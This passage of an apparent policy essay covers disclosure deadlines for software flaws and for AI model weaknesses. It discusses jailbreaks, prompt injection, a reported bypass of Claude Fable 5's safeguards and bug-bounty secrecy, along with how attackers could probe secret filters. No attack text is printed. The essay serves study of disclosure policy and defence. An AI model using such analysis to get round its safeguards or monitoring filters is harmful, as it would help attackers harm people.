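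Independent discovery of the same kind of flaw, which The Decoder blamed for the failure, is at best part of the explanation. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), SiCk says he wrote one of the public exploits after working out the flaw from a fix that a maintainer had already put into a public development copy of Linux. A well-known security researcher had pointed out in public that the fix resembled the one for Copy Fail. SiCk said he had no contact with anyone in the embargo and did not know when it was due to end, and he apologised to Kim.

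Other people may still have found the flaw without seeing the fix. Theori, the company that discovered Copy Fail, had found more flaws in the same part of Linux and reported them privately. The Record could not identify the person whose exploit had prompted Kim to publish.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If several people are finding a flaw independently, a shorter embargo reduces the time in which one of them can use it. If people are learning about it from a public fix, the remedy is to shorten the time between that fix and an update that users can install, and cutting Project Zero's deadline to 30 days would not necessarily do that. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, keep that time short by repairing serious flaws in a private copy of the code and making the repair public no more than 48 hours before the release. They warn distributors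 at most seven days ahead, which is the longest embargo that the distributors' mailing list accepts.

### Objections from vendors and volunteers

Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws, and their main worry was that suddenly shortening the deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers. Microsoft took at least 75 days to fix each of the twelve Windows flaws in the team's 2025 list, so a 60-day deadline would have made all twelve public before they were fixed unless Microsoft had worked faster. Silvanovich agreed that secrecy still has some value in the short term, and the team is lowering the deadline in stages for that reason.

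Vendors' speed depends partly on what each fix costs them. If AI tools cut that cost by three quarters, the vendor in the payroll example would meet the 30-day deadline it otherwise missed. But in Schoen's figures for web browsers, writing the code took only a small part of the time, and models may do less to speed up testing and release.

Vendors complain that they have to fix the flaws Project Zero reports before more severe ones. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that this complaint was fair, but that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline. His reply misses part of the objection, because attackers may be just as close to finding the more severe flaw that the vendor has put off. Project Zero hopes that vendors will eventually be able to fix everything quickly, which would remove the conflict.

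Another worry was that some vendors would decide they couldn't meet the deadline and stop trying. Publication would still give them a reason to finish the patch, since their customers would then be under attack, but they might finish no sooner than before. The gradual schedule is meant to prevent this too.

Outside the consultation, people worried mostly about volunteers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Silvanovich answered that volunteer projects had taken less than 30 days to fix every flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except one that took 31.

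This is encouraging evidence that volunteers can meet a 30-day deadline, but it comes from a team whose reports are unusually clear, and it doesn't show what other work the volunteers put off to meet the deadline. It also suggests that the slowest vendors aren't those with the fewest staff, since most of the overdue flaws on Project Zero's list were in Google's own products. A volunteer project can often release a fix as soon as it works, whereas a phone maker has to test the fix on many devices and may depend on other companies.

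### How many flaws maintainers can fix

Deadlines do little good when maintainers have more work than they can do. A project that receives reports of twenty flaws a month and can fix ten will leave ten unfixed each month, whether the deadline is 30 days or 90. Anthropic wrote in its first update on Project Glasswing, in May 2026, that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws.

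In November, Garrity counted only 217 Glasswing flaws that maintainers had fixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported his figures with two wrong percentages. It said the 4,866 flaws that were reported but not marked as fixed were almost 13% of the 5,276 valid entries in Anthropic's public ledger, but they are 92% of those entries and almost 13% of all 37,966 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged. It also put the 217 fixed flaws at less than 0.5% of the candidates, but the correct figure is 0.57%. The share of candidates fixed is a poor measure of how maintainers performed, because nobody had yet told them about most of the candidates.

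A better comparison uses only the flaws that maintainers had heard about. The table compares Anthropic's own totals for 2 November, published on its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), with Garrity's count from the ledger.

| | Garrity's count | Anthropic's dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 5,083 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 217 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The two sources list almost the same number of reports, but the dashboard lists nearly three times as many fixes. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September, when the ledger had 202 fixes and the dashboard 421, and he suspected careless record-keeping. The gap could also come from a delay in updating the ledger, where Anthropic identifies a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, which can be weeks after the patch, and may not mark it as fixed before then.

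Garrity's claim that fixes have stalled depends on which source is used. The ledger gained 15 fixes between his two counts, but the dashboard gained 208. Neither number measures how many users are safe, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has repaired it, even if no one has installed the repair.

Even on the dashboard's figures, maintainers are falling behind. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to totals quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported about 3,500 more and maintainers had patched another 532. Reported flaws without a patch had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

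Many of those reports were recent, which makes the 12.4% look worse than it is. But even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 61% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no patch more than five months later. The real share could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic stopped counting many reports in November after finding that they duplicated its other reports (*About this dashboard*, 2026). (The duplicates Garrity counted in the ledger are of this kind, so they are not evidence that outsiders had found the same flaws.) By comparison, vendors fixed about 85% of the flaws in Project Zero's reports within 90 days. Project Zero enforced its deadline more strictly, but it also sent far fewer reports and chose them more carefully, so the comparison can't show how much the deadline contributed.

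Some unfixed reports may not need a deadline. On 5 November, curl received 45 reports at once from OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches open-source code for flaws and that curl had asked to join. Daniel Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the final count, which replaces the partial one reported in the press. Five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

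Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but described bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. He also noted that curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowers the number recorded. Someone still had to read all 45 reports, and eleven of the bugs had not been fixed when he wrote.

Anthropic also found a serious flaw in curl and reported it on 15 September. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and cut their release cycle from eight weeks to six. Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* gave 14 October as the release date, 29 days after the report and one day inside the 30-day limit that Anthropic will apply from January. So an overloaded project could just about meet that limit for a flaw it treated as urgent. But the project had announced in *curl summer of bliss* that it would accept no vulnerability reports in July 2026. If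 somebody had tried to report a flaw on 1 July, a 30-day deadline would have passed before anyone at curl read the report.

Stenberg later responded to the flood of reports by speeding up disclosure instead of asking for more time. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker straight away, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. He explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that the key maintainers were close to their limit. Anyone can help with a public report, whereas only a few trusted people can work on a private one. He accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to use these flaws. More than 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were below high severity, so its maintainers have chosen full disclosure for most of them.

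Anthropic tries to reduce the strain by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends a project many reports. The deadlines don't account for the delay this causes, because the clock starts only when the maintainer receives the report. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but only 1,862 of the findings they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, and some were waiting because Anthropic and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. A maintainer can't repair a waiting flaw unless someone else finds it first. In September, Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

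## How does a weakness in an AI model differ from a software flaw?

A disclosure deadline assumes the vendor can fix the flaw and its customers will want to install the fix. Both assumptions can fail when the weakness is in an AI model. The developer may only be able to make the weakness harder to exploit, rather than remove it, and the person who would have to install the fix may be an attacker, who would not want it.

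Many of these weaknesses are in a model's safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. A safeguard may be training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, or a filter that checks requests and answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. Where the model runs also matters a lot. A hosted model stays on machines the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download and run it.

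*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies, leaves open whether AI weaknesses differ enough from software flaws to need their own rules. Existing rules easily cover a weakness that lets an attacker run code on a company's servers, but they fit a jailbreak less well.

### Why software is a favourable case

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that AI researchers had borrowed ideas about publication from computer security without checking whether those ideas fitted AI. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its text-generating model GPT-2 because it feared misuse such as fake news. It called the gradual release that followed "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

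OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from software security. A team at the University of Washington published Grover, a model built to write fake news. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that security through obscurity doesn't work. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. One of them thought OpenAI's delay of several months was too long, because embargoes on software flaws often last about a month.

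Shevlane and Dafoe thought that these arguments often make sense for software but may not for AI. In their framework, the effect of publication depends on five main questions:

- Would attackers get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or from one another?
- Can they understand it and use it, and what else would they need?
- Do defenders already know about the problem, and would publication get more people to work on it?
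- Does an effective defence exist?
- How hard is it to get that defence to everyone who needs it?

A publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use its findings but not to have discovered them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code widens it to include people with very little skill.

For software, the answers to most of these questions favor disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret protects users less.

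Disclosure helps defenders less in some other fields than it does in software. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out the master key of a large building from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Publishing how to enrich uranium would help defenders even less, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a stronger bunker.

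Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse was more like the locks than like software. Criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. A program that detects synthetic speech might help, but somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

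A jailbreak is only partly like research that people could misuse. Unlike that research, it is a flaw in a product, which the developer can try to repair. But like it, a jailbreak gives attackers access to abilities that they then use on other people, whose defences the developer can't repair.

### Is the comparison with software fair?

Shevlane and Dafoe were too optimistic about software, because many customers install patches late or never. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes power grids and similar systems that stay unpatched for years or decades because they have to run without interruption or the software's developer has gone out of business. The difference between software and AI is therefore smaller than they suggested, but this is a reason to be more cautious about publishing some software flaws, not less cautious about AI.

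A stronger objection is that publication does little harm if attackers can do the same thing in another way. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applies this test to the release of open-weight models, considering how much a model adds to the risk from existing tools, given existing defences. It also criticises an earlier analysis of cybersecurity for never comparing open models with internet searches or closed models. The paper found the evidence of added risk lacking in many cases, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). That was a fair criticism of the studies then available, but models have become much more capable since, so the same test may give a different result now.

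Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turned the argument into a formula. Suppose that a developer withholds a model and that a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance that the group still has no substitute after t years is

e^(−λt)

so this is how much an immediate release would have added to its chance of having the capability. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, release would have added 39 percentage points for those attackers and 50 for the defenders. But it would have added nearly 100 for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get such a model.

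The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak. Publishing one does little for a spy agency that can get equivalent help elsewhere, but a lot for a petty criminal who can't. Each of the four policies Commey compared, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, came out best for some inputs, and he doesn't conclude that release is usually better.

Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication matters less if attackers could discover the same thing themselves. But they don't think researchers can justify publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it, because if every group reasoned that way, they would all publish. They want each researcher to ask what decision the whole field should make.

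Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, point out that hiding a flaw doesn't remove it, and that computer security researchers faced similar hostility before disclosure became normal. They think outside scrutiny would make AI systems more robust too. But they also found differences between AI and software, and one is that it may be unclear whom to tell about a weakness. If a model reveals private data it was trained on, the finder could tell the developer, the data's owner or the people described in it, and their interests may conflict.

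### What a fix achieves

SQL injection is a software flaw that lets a website visitor enter text that the site's database runs as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the text separately from the commands. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document that an AI model will read. A language model receives instructions and documents as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no separate channel for commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against treating the two alike because he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

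Jailbreaks are a different attack, in which the user tries to defeat the model's safeguards, but they seem about as hard to eliminate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that making any model completely resistant to them is probably impossible.

That statement followed an unusual case of a developer responding to a weakness in its model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way round the model's safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new filter. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and the model returned the next day.

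Anthropic reported that the new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. A patch for the mail server would stop the attack every time without blocking ordinary attachments. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In this case, Anthropic says the answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

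But the fix took effect at once for every user, as fixes do for any software that runs only on the vendor's machines. The developer of a hosted model can also withdraw it or close an attacker's account. Attackers never get a copy of the old filter or the new one, so they can't compare the two.

Outsiders can't inspect the filter for the same reason. They can send requests and see what gets blocked, but they can't easily tell from the results whether the developer has fixed the underlying weakness or only blocked the reported examples. Anthropic had a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the testers thought both were extremely strong. That is better evidence than the company's own opinion of its safeguards, but it still relies on the company's account of the test.

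A developer can't fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that flaws can persist because improvements depend on the people who use and adapt the model. Jailbreaks are a worse problem than slow installation, because a software patch protects the person who installs it, while someone who wants harmful help has good reason to keep the old copy. Sophisticated users can also remove the safeguards altogether, so they don't need a jailbreak.

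### Who can use it and who is harmed

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI weaknesses, like flaws in shared code, can affect products from more than one developer. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls weaknesses that affect many systems "universal flaws". (Anthropic uses "universal jailbreak" differently, to mean a prompt that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour in one model.) Companies don't pass reports on to each other by default, so the finder has to report the flaw to each affected company. If an affected model is open-weight, no embargo can last until every copy is fixed.

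Some jailbreaks take expert prompting and many retries, while others work the first time for anyone who has the text. The skill required is one of four criteria in a proposed severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The others are how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, and how easily people can find it.

These criteria are close to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about attackers, but none of the criteria covers whether potential victims could defend themselves. The technique in the Amazon report appears to add little to existing tools, since Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and the government had judged the report serious enough to restrict the model.

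The mail server's customers were also the potential victims, and they could install the fix, switch off attachments or change to another product. A criminal can use a jailbroken model to defraud someone who has never used it and so has none of these options. Such victims can't take their business elsewhere, so the developer has less to lose. In Arora, Telang and Xu's economic model, a vendor that bears less of the harm takes longer to fix the flaw.

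Prompt injection is an exception because the victim is often the organisation using the model, and that organisation can protect itself without a fix. David C advises limiting what the system can do, for example by denying it access to sensitive tools while it reads messages from strangers. Publishing the weakness gives the organisation a good reason to do this.

| Question | Software that customers install | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
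|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer remove the weakness? | Usually, and completely | Often only in part | Not from copies already downloaded |
| How soon does a fix take effect? | When each customer installs it | At once, for everyone | Never, if the attacker keeps an old copy |
| Does it affect other developers? | Often, if they share code | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| How much skill does an attack need? | Often little once exploit code is public | From very little to a lot, and the developer may notice attempts | The same, but the developer can't see attempts |
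| Who is harmed? | Mostly customers | Often people who don't use the model | Often people who don't use the model |
| Can outsiders verify the fix? | Yes, by testing the patch themselves | Only partly, by sending requests | Yes for a new version, but old copies remain in use |

### The break-even example for models

These differences can change which policy is best for a single weakness. Suppose again that attackers need 150 days on average to find the weakness themselves, that secret attacks do as much harm per day as public ones, and that we count the harm over the first 300 days.

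For the hosted model, the developer takes 7 days to train a new filter if a researcher publishes the jailbreak, and 14 days if she reports it privately. The filter stops 90% of the harm. For the open-weight model, the developer releases a corrected version after 30 days, but attackers keep the old one. The payroll program still gets a complete fix after 60 or 90 days, which everyone installs at once. All these numbers are invented.

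The table gives the expected harm in days of full attack, so ten days at 10% of the harm count as one.

| Policy | Payroll program | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 60 | 36 | 300 |
| Report privately, publish after the fix | 22 | 29 | 273 |
| Report privately, never publish | 22 | 18 | 170 |

For the payroll program, publishing after the fix adds no harm, because the attack no longer works on anyone. For the hosted model, it adds 11 or 12 days of harm, because more attackers learn a technique that still works a tenth of the time. The imperfect filter has the same effect as customers who never install a patch. If the filter stopped every attack, publishing after the fix would add no harm, and coordinated disclosure would suit hosted models even better than it suits software.

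For the hosted model, immediate publication beats permanent secrecy only if attackers would find the weakness on their own in less than about a week on average, compared with about 32 days for the payroll program. For the open-weight model, immediate publication never beats secrecy, however quickly attackers would find the weakness, because there is no effective fix for publication to speed up.

A deadline also loses its purpose, because the open-weight developer could release its corrected version in 10 days instead of 30 without stopping any attacks that use old copies. The threat of publication could still make the developer test its next model more carefully before release. That might justify publishing, but only if the benefit outweighed the harm from 130 extra days of attacks.

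The result for open-weight models depends heavily on the assumption that attackers have no substitute. If 90% of the harm would come from people who have already stripped out the safeguards, publication makes no difference to them, and permanent secrecy saves only 13 days out of 300. Publication would then be the better policy if it helped potential victims prevent just over 4% of the harm, for instance because banks learned what to look for. If attackers had no substitute, it would have to prevent about 43%.

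Unlike the other two, the developer of a hosted model can suspend the model on the day of publication and restore it a week later with the new filter. Immediate publication then does about 29 days of harm, the same as waiting for the fix. But every customer loses the service for a week, and few developers would want to do that for each jailbreak.

### Secret filters and Kerckhoffs's principle

If publishing a jailbreak can still do harm after the fix, a developer might also want to hide how its filters work. But relying on that secrecy seems to violate Kerckhoffs's principle, which implies that a filter should work even if attackers know everything about it except a key that the developer can easily change.

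It isn't obvious what would count as the key to a filter. *Increased security through open source* (2008), an essay on Kerckhoffs's rule, notes that in his day a system's design hardly differed from its implementation, but for a filter the two are very different. Anthropic has said publicly that smaller AI systems check Fable 5's requests and answers, and that it deliberately sets them to block some harmless requests. As far as its announcement shows, it has not released their trained parameters.

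Those parameters make a poor key because they are hard to replace. Training a new filter takes time, and the new one may block more harmless requests. If the developer trains it on similar examples, it may have many of the same blind spots, so an attacker may not have to start again. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes something closer to a key, in an image classifier whose design and training data are public and which depends on one small secret component. Even if this works for images, it might not stop people from getting a harmful request past a filter by rephrasing it.

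Secrecy still has some value for a hosted filter. The developer never has to hand out copies of it, as an army does with its cipher machines. According to *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), Kerckhoffs's principle also requires a system to withstand unhindered probing, but a developer can hinder attackers' probing. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of revealing a gap in the filter. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the gap has an 82% chance of staying hidden from an attacker with one account. If the attacker can open 50 accounts, that chance falls to 0.004%.

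A secret filter can slow attackers down, but the developer shouldn't depend on its secrecy. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) reached much the same view of secret defences in machine learning, which make attacks harder until the attacker adapts. Hiding a filter that ships with an open-weight model is pointless, because attackers can study it on their own computers for as long as they like, or delete it.

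Hiding a filter may also discourage honest researchers more than criminals. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) modelled hackers who choose which systems to examine. Criminals usually gain more from a weakness than honest researchers do, so they are more willing to make the effort to study a closed system.

In a simplified version, ten criminals and ten honest researchers are equally skilled. Being first to find a bypass is worth €50,000 to a criminal and €5,000 to a researcher, and learning enough about a secret filter to search for one costs €4,000. If only criminals search, each has a one in ten chance of being first, worth €5,000 on average, which is more than the cost. A researcher who joined them could expect about €450, so no researcher searches, and a criminal always finds the bypass first. If the developer documents the filter and studying it costs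 nothing, all twenty search, and a researcher is first half the time.

Park and Park proved that, with enough hackers, criminals are more likely to be first to break a closed system than an open one. But their model covers only who finds a weakness first, so it leaves out the delay that secrecy is supposed to cause. It also assumes that a weakness gets fixed when an honest person finds it, which is doubtful for a jailbreak and false for an open-weight model already in circulation.

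Their definition of openness is broad and includes paying researchers for reports and promising not to sue them. A developer could therefore keep its filter secret from the public and still make it cheap for honest people to examine. In the simplified example, if the developer gave the ten researchers the documentation privately, they would be first at least half the time, and each criminal would still have to pay €4,000. With twenty people competing, a criminal's chance of winning would be worth only €2,500, so some criminals would give up.

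## What happens when weaknesses in AI safeguards are published?

There seems to be no controlled study of what happens after someone publishes a jailbreak. Researchers would have to compare published jailbreaks with similar unpublished ones to see which ones developers blocked sooner and which ones attackers used more. The available evidence is a handful of cases, some known mainly from the company involved. This is partly because developers that pay for jailbreaks usually require the finder to keep them secret.

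### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

Software companies have long run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders who report flaws, but AI developers were slow to include jailbreaks. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that many developers' programmes specifically excluded jailbreaks, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was then offering up to $15,000 for a discovery, and a later programme offered up to $25,000, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

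These programmes are selective. Applicants to OpenAI's programme give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone can report to the company's public programme, but OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* lists jailbreaks as out of scope for it.

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave found in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both have a professional interest in the subject, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

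Google has said that disclosure programmes are not the right solution for jailbreaks, because such weaknesses take long-term work across several disciplines to fix. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that users could flag a bad answer but had nowhere to explain the method that produced it. They also disputed Google's reason, since a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

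In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI), with redacted evidence that the model had given detailed guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on his report, but he had no way to know.

Testing can also put researchers at risk. Asking a model for harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies, so a researcher may lose her account or fear a lawsuit. Companies that promise not to sue people who look for ordinary security flaws may not extend the promise to jailbreaks. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

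### Secrecy after the fix

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak, even a resolved one, without the company's consent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) applied its non-disclosure agreement to all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither company gives an end date for the secrecy.

Anthropic treats software flaws differently. When its models find a flaw in someone else's product, it aims to publish it within 30 or 45 days. It also tells people who report ordinary flaws in its own systems that it fully supports their right to publish.

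One reasonable argument for the difference is that a jailbreak may still work some of the time after the fix. That is a reason to withhold the technique, but not to stop a finder from saying that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was, or how long the developer took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that covers the full prompts and harmful answers but lets the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. It would also let the finder tell governments and other affected developers about the jailbreak.

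Permanent secrecy also removes the threat of publication. In the earlier example of a hosted model, permanent secrecy did less harm than publishing after the fix, but that assumed the developer took 14 days to fix the weakness either way. If a developer that expects no publication takes more than about 68 days, permanent secrecy does more harm than a 14-day fix followed by publication. Outsiders can't tell how often developers take that long, because the NDAs also cover the dates.

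Some people who find weaknesses won't accept these terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what was wrong with it, especially when the company might not pay. Many people post their jailbreaks on the social network X instead. Others could sell them, a danger Anthropic has raised as a reason for paying researchers well.

Anthropic now has one reporting channel that is more open, for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can use it without signing an NDA, publish after agreeing on the timing, and report the same technique to other developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the channel because of outside pressure, after a US government order in June led the company to suspend the model. They point out that Anthropic has no equivalent channel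 for chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may also have judged that publication is more dangerous in those areas, although that wouldn't justify keeping every detail secret.

### Telling other developers and governments

When a technical flaw affects several AI companies, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks the finder to report it to each one separately. But a finder who has signed one developer's NDA may not be free to report a jailbreak to the others.

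Developers can also tell each other about weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, share this information. Outsiders don't know how much members use the agreement. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, but confidential sharing would be hard to detect.

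Governments can also check a fix without publishing the technique. After the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic promised to quickly tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests developers' models and safeguards. Government testing is useful where a public test would teach attackers the method, but the public usually learns only a brief conclusion, sometimes in the developer's words.

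### Proposals for a reporting system

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, thought the main difficulty was deciding what counts as a flaw. People expect a spam filter to miss an occasional message, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy way to get any message past the filter is valuable. Likewise, a report of one bad answer from a model is less useful than a report of a procedure that produces a bad answer every time.

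They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. The developer would have to state both in a model card, a public document about what the model is for and what its known limits are. The process would then work as follows:

1. The finder submits examples of inputs and of answers the model should not have given.
2. The developer checks that the examples support the report, and that the behaviour conflicts with the model card.
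3. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data from the developer.
4. After acceptance, an automatic system keeps the examples and tests later versions of the model with them, because a weakness can return.

The appeal would help finders who now have to accept the developer's judgement. But the developer also writes the model card, so it could avoid reports by declaring a weakness out of scope. Cattell and colleagues allow this in some cases, such as when a model is released with no protections. They would bring any use that becomes common into scope, whatever the card said. That might not help much with the most dangerous misuse, which could be very rare.

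In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues from more than a dozen institutions made a broader proposal, which Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes in three parts. The first is a standard report, with rules of good conduct for people who find flaws. The second is legal protection against lawsuits and technical protection against losing accounts, for people who follow those rules. The third is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to the affected developers and keep a public record of what those developers did. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* supports a similar centre, where developers could subscribe to every report that mentions their models.

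Part of this now exists in FLARE-AI, which Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre launched in July 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Someone who finds a flaw can write one report and choose who should receive it. The intended recipients include dozens of developers, agencies and databases, but only a few had agreed to take reports at launch.

Telling more people about a jailbreak also makes it more likely to leak before developers respond. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five recipients and 45% with thirty. Some recipients may also be unable to do anything useful with the report, such as developers of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. A sensible coordinator would send the full technique to the few who can act on it and a general warning to the rest. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally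 by default, which at least avoids creating a single collection for attackers to steal.

### What is known about the effects

Most reporting systems don't collect the information needed to study the effects of publishing flaws. Of the 12 that Longpre and colleagues examined, only Google's and CERT/CC's asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to. A researcher with the other systems' records would struggle to tell which flaws had been published.

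Outsiders can't easily measure how long a jailbreak keeps working. A developer can change a hosted model without announcing it, and they can't then return to the old version to repeat the test. Even if the model hasn't changed, a few failed attempts are weak evidence that the jailbreak has stopped working. If a new filter still lets it through 5% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no successes and may wrongly report that the developer has fixed it.

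There is some evidence that old jailbreaking techniques remain useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, all built by combining simple techniques that were already public. So publication had not led every developer to block such combinations. The result doesn't show how long any single technique kept working, or whether the other two models were safer because their developers had read about the techniques.

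The evidence on response times is mixed and comes from very few cases:

- Researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing. Cattell and colleagues use the case as an example of good practice, but they don't say when OpenAI responded or whether the deadline made any difference.
- Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order. That is quick, but its product was offline, which is a much stronger incentive than bad publicity. It also isn't clear that the weakness deserved such urgency. In a report quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris, who had read the account of the bypass, judged that the model was working as intended.
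- Someone also posted a public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 that June. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, the result was an argument over whether it was a jailbreak at all, with little evidence that others could reproduce.

Anthropic's draft severity scale could make it harder in future to compare how developers respond to published and confidential jailbreaks. Discoverability is one of the scale's four criteria, and a jailbreak gets the full score for it if the technique is already public, or zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense, because more attackers can use a public technique. But if developers respond faster to higher scores, the scale itself will lead them to respond faster to published jailbreaks, and a finder who feels ignored will have a reason to publish.

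Nobody has shown whether publication increases misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Attackers clearly want these techniques, but the reports don't show where the attackers learned them. Some may have come from public posts, and others from private sellers or the attackers' own experiments.

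The developer of a hosted model could investigate the effects of publication better than most software vendors can. It could search its stored requests for a technique, both before and after the publication date, as the honeypot researchers searched old network traffic. A reporting centre could test each jailbreak every week on every affected model. For low-severity weaknesses, it could also randomly assign embargoes of 30 or 90 days and compare how soon developers responded. None of these methods would work for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer.

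### The Paraphrase Project

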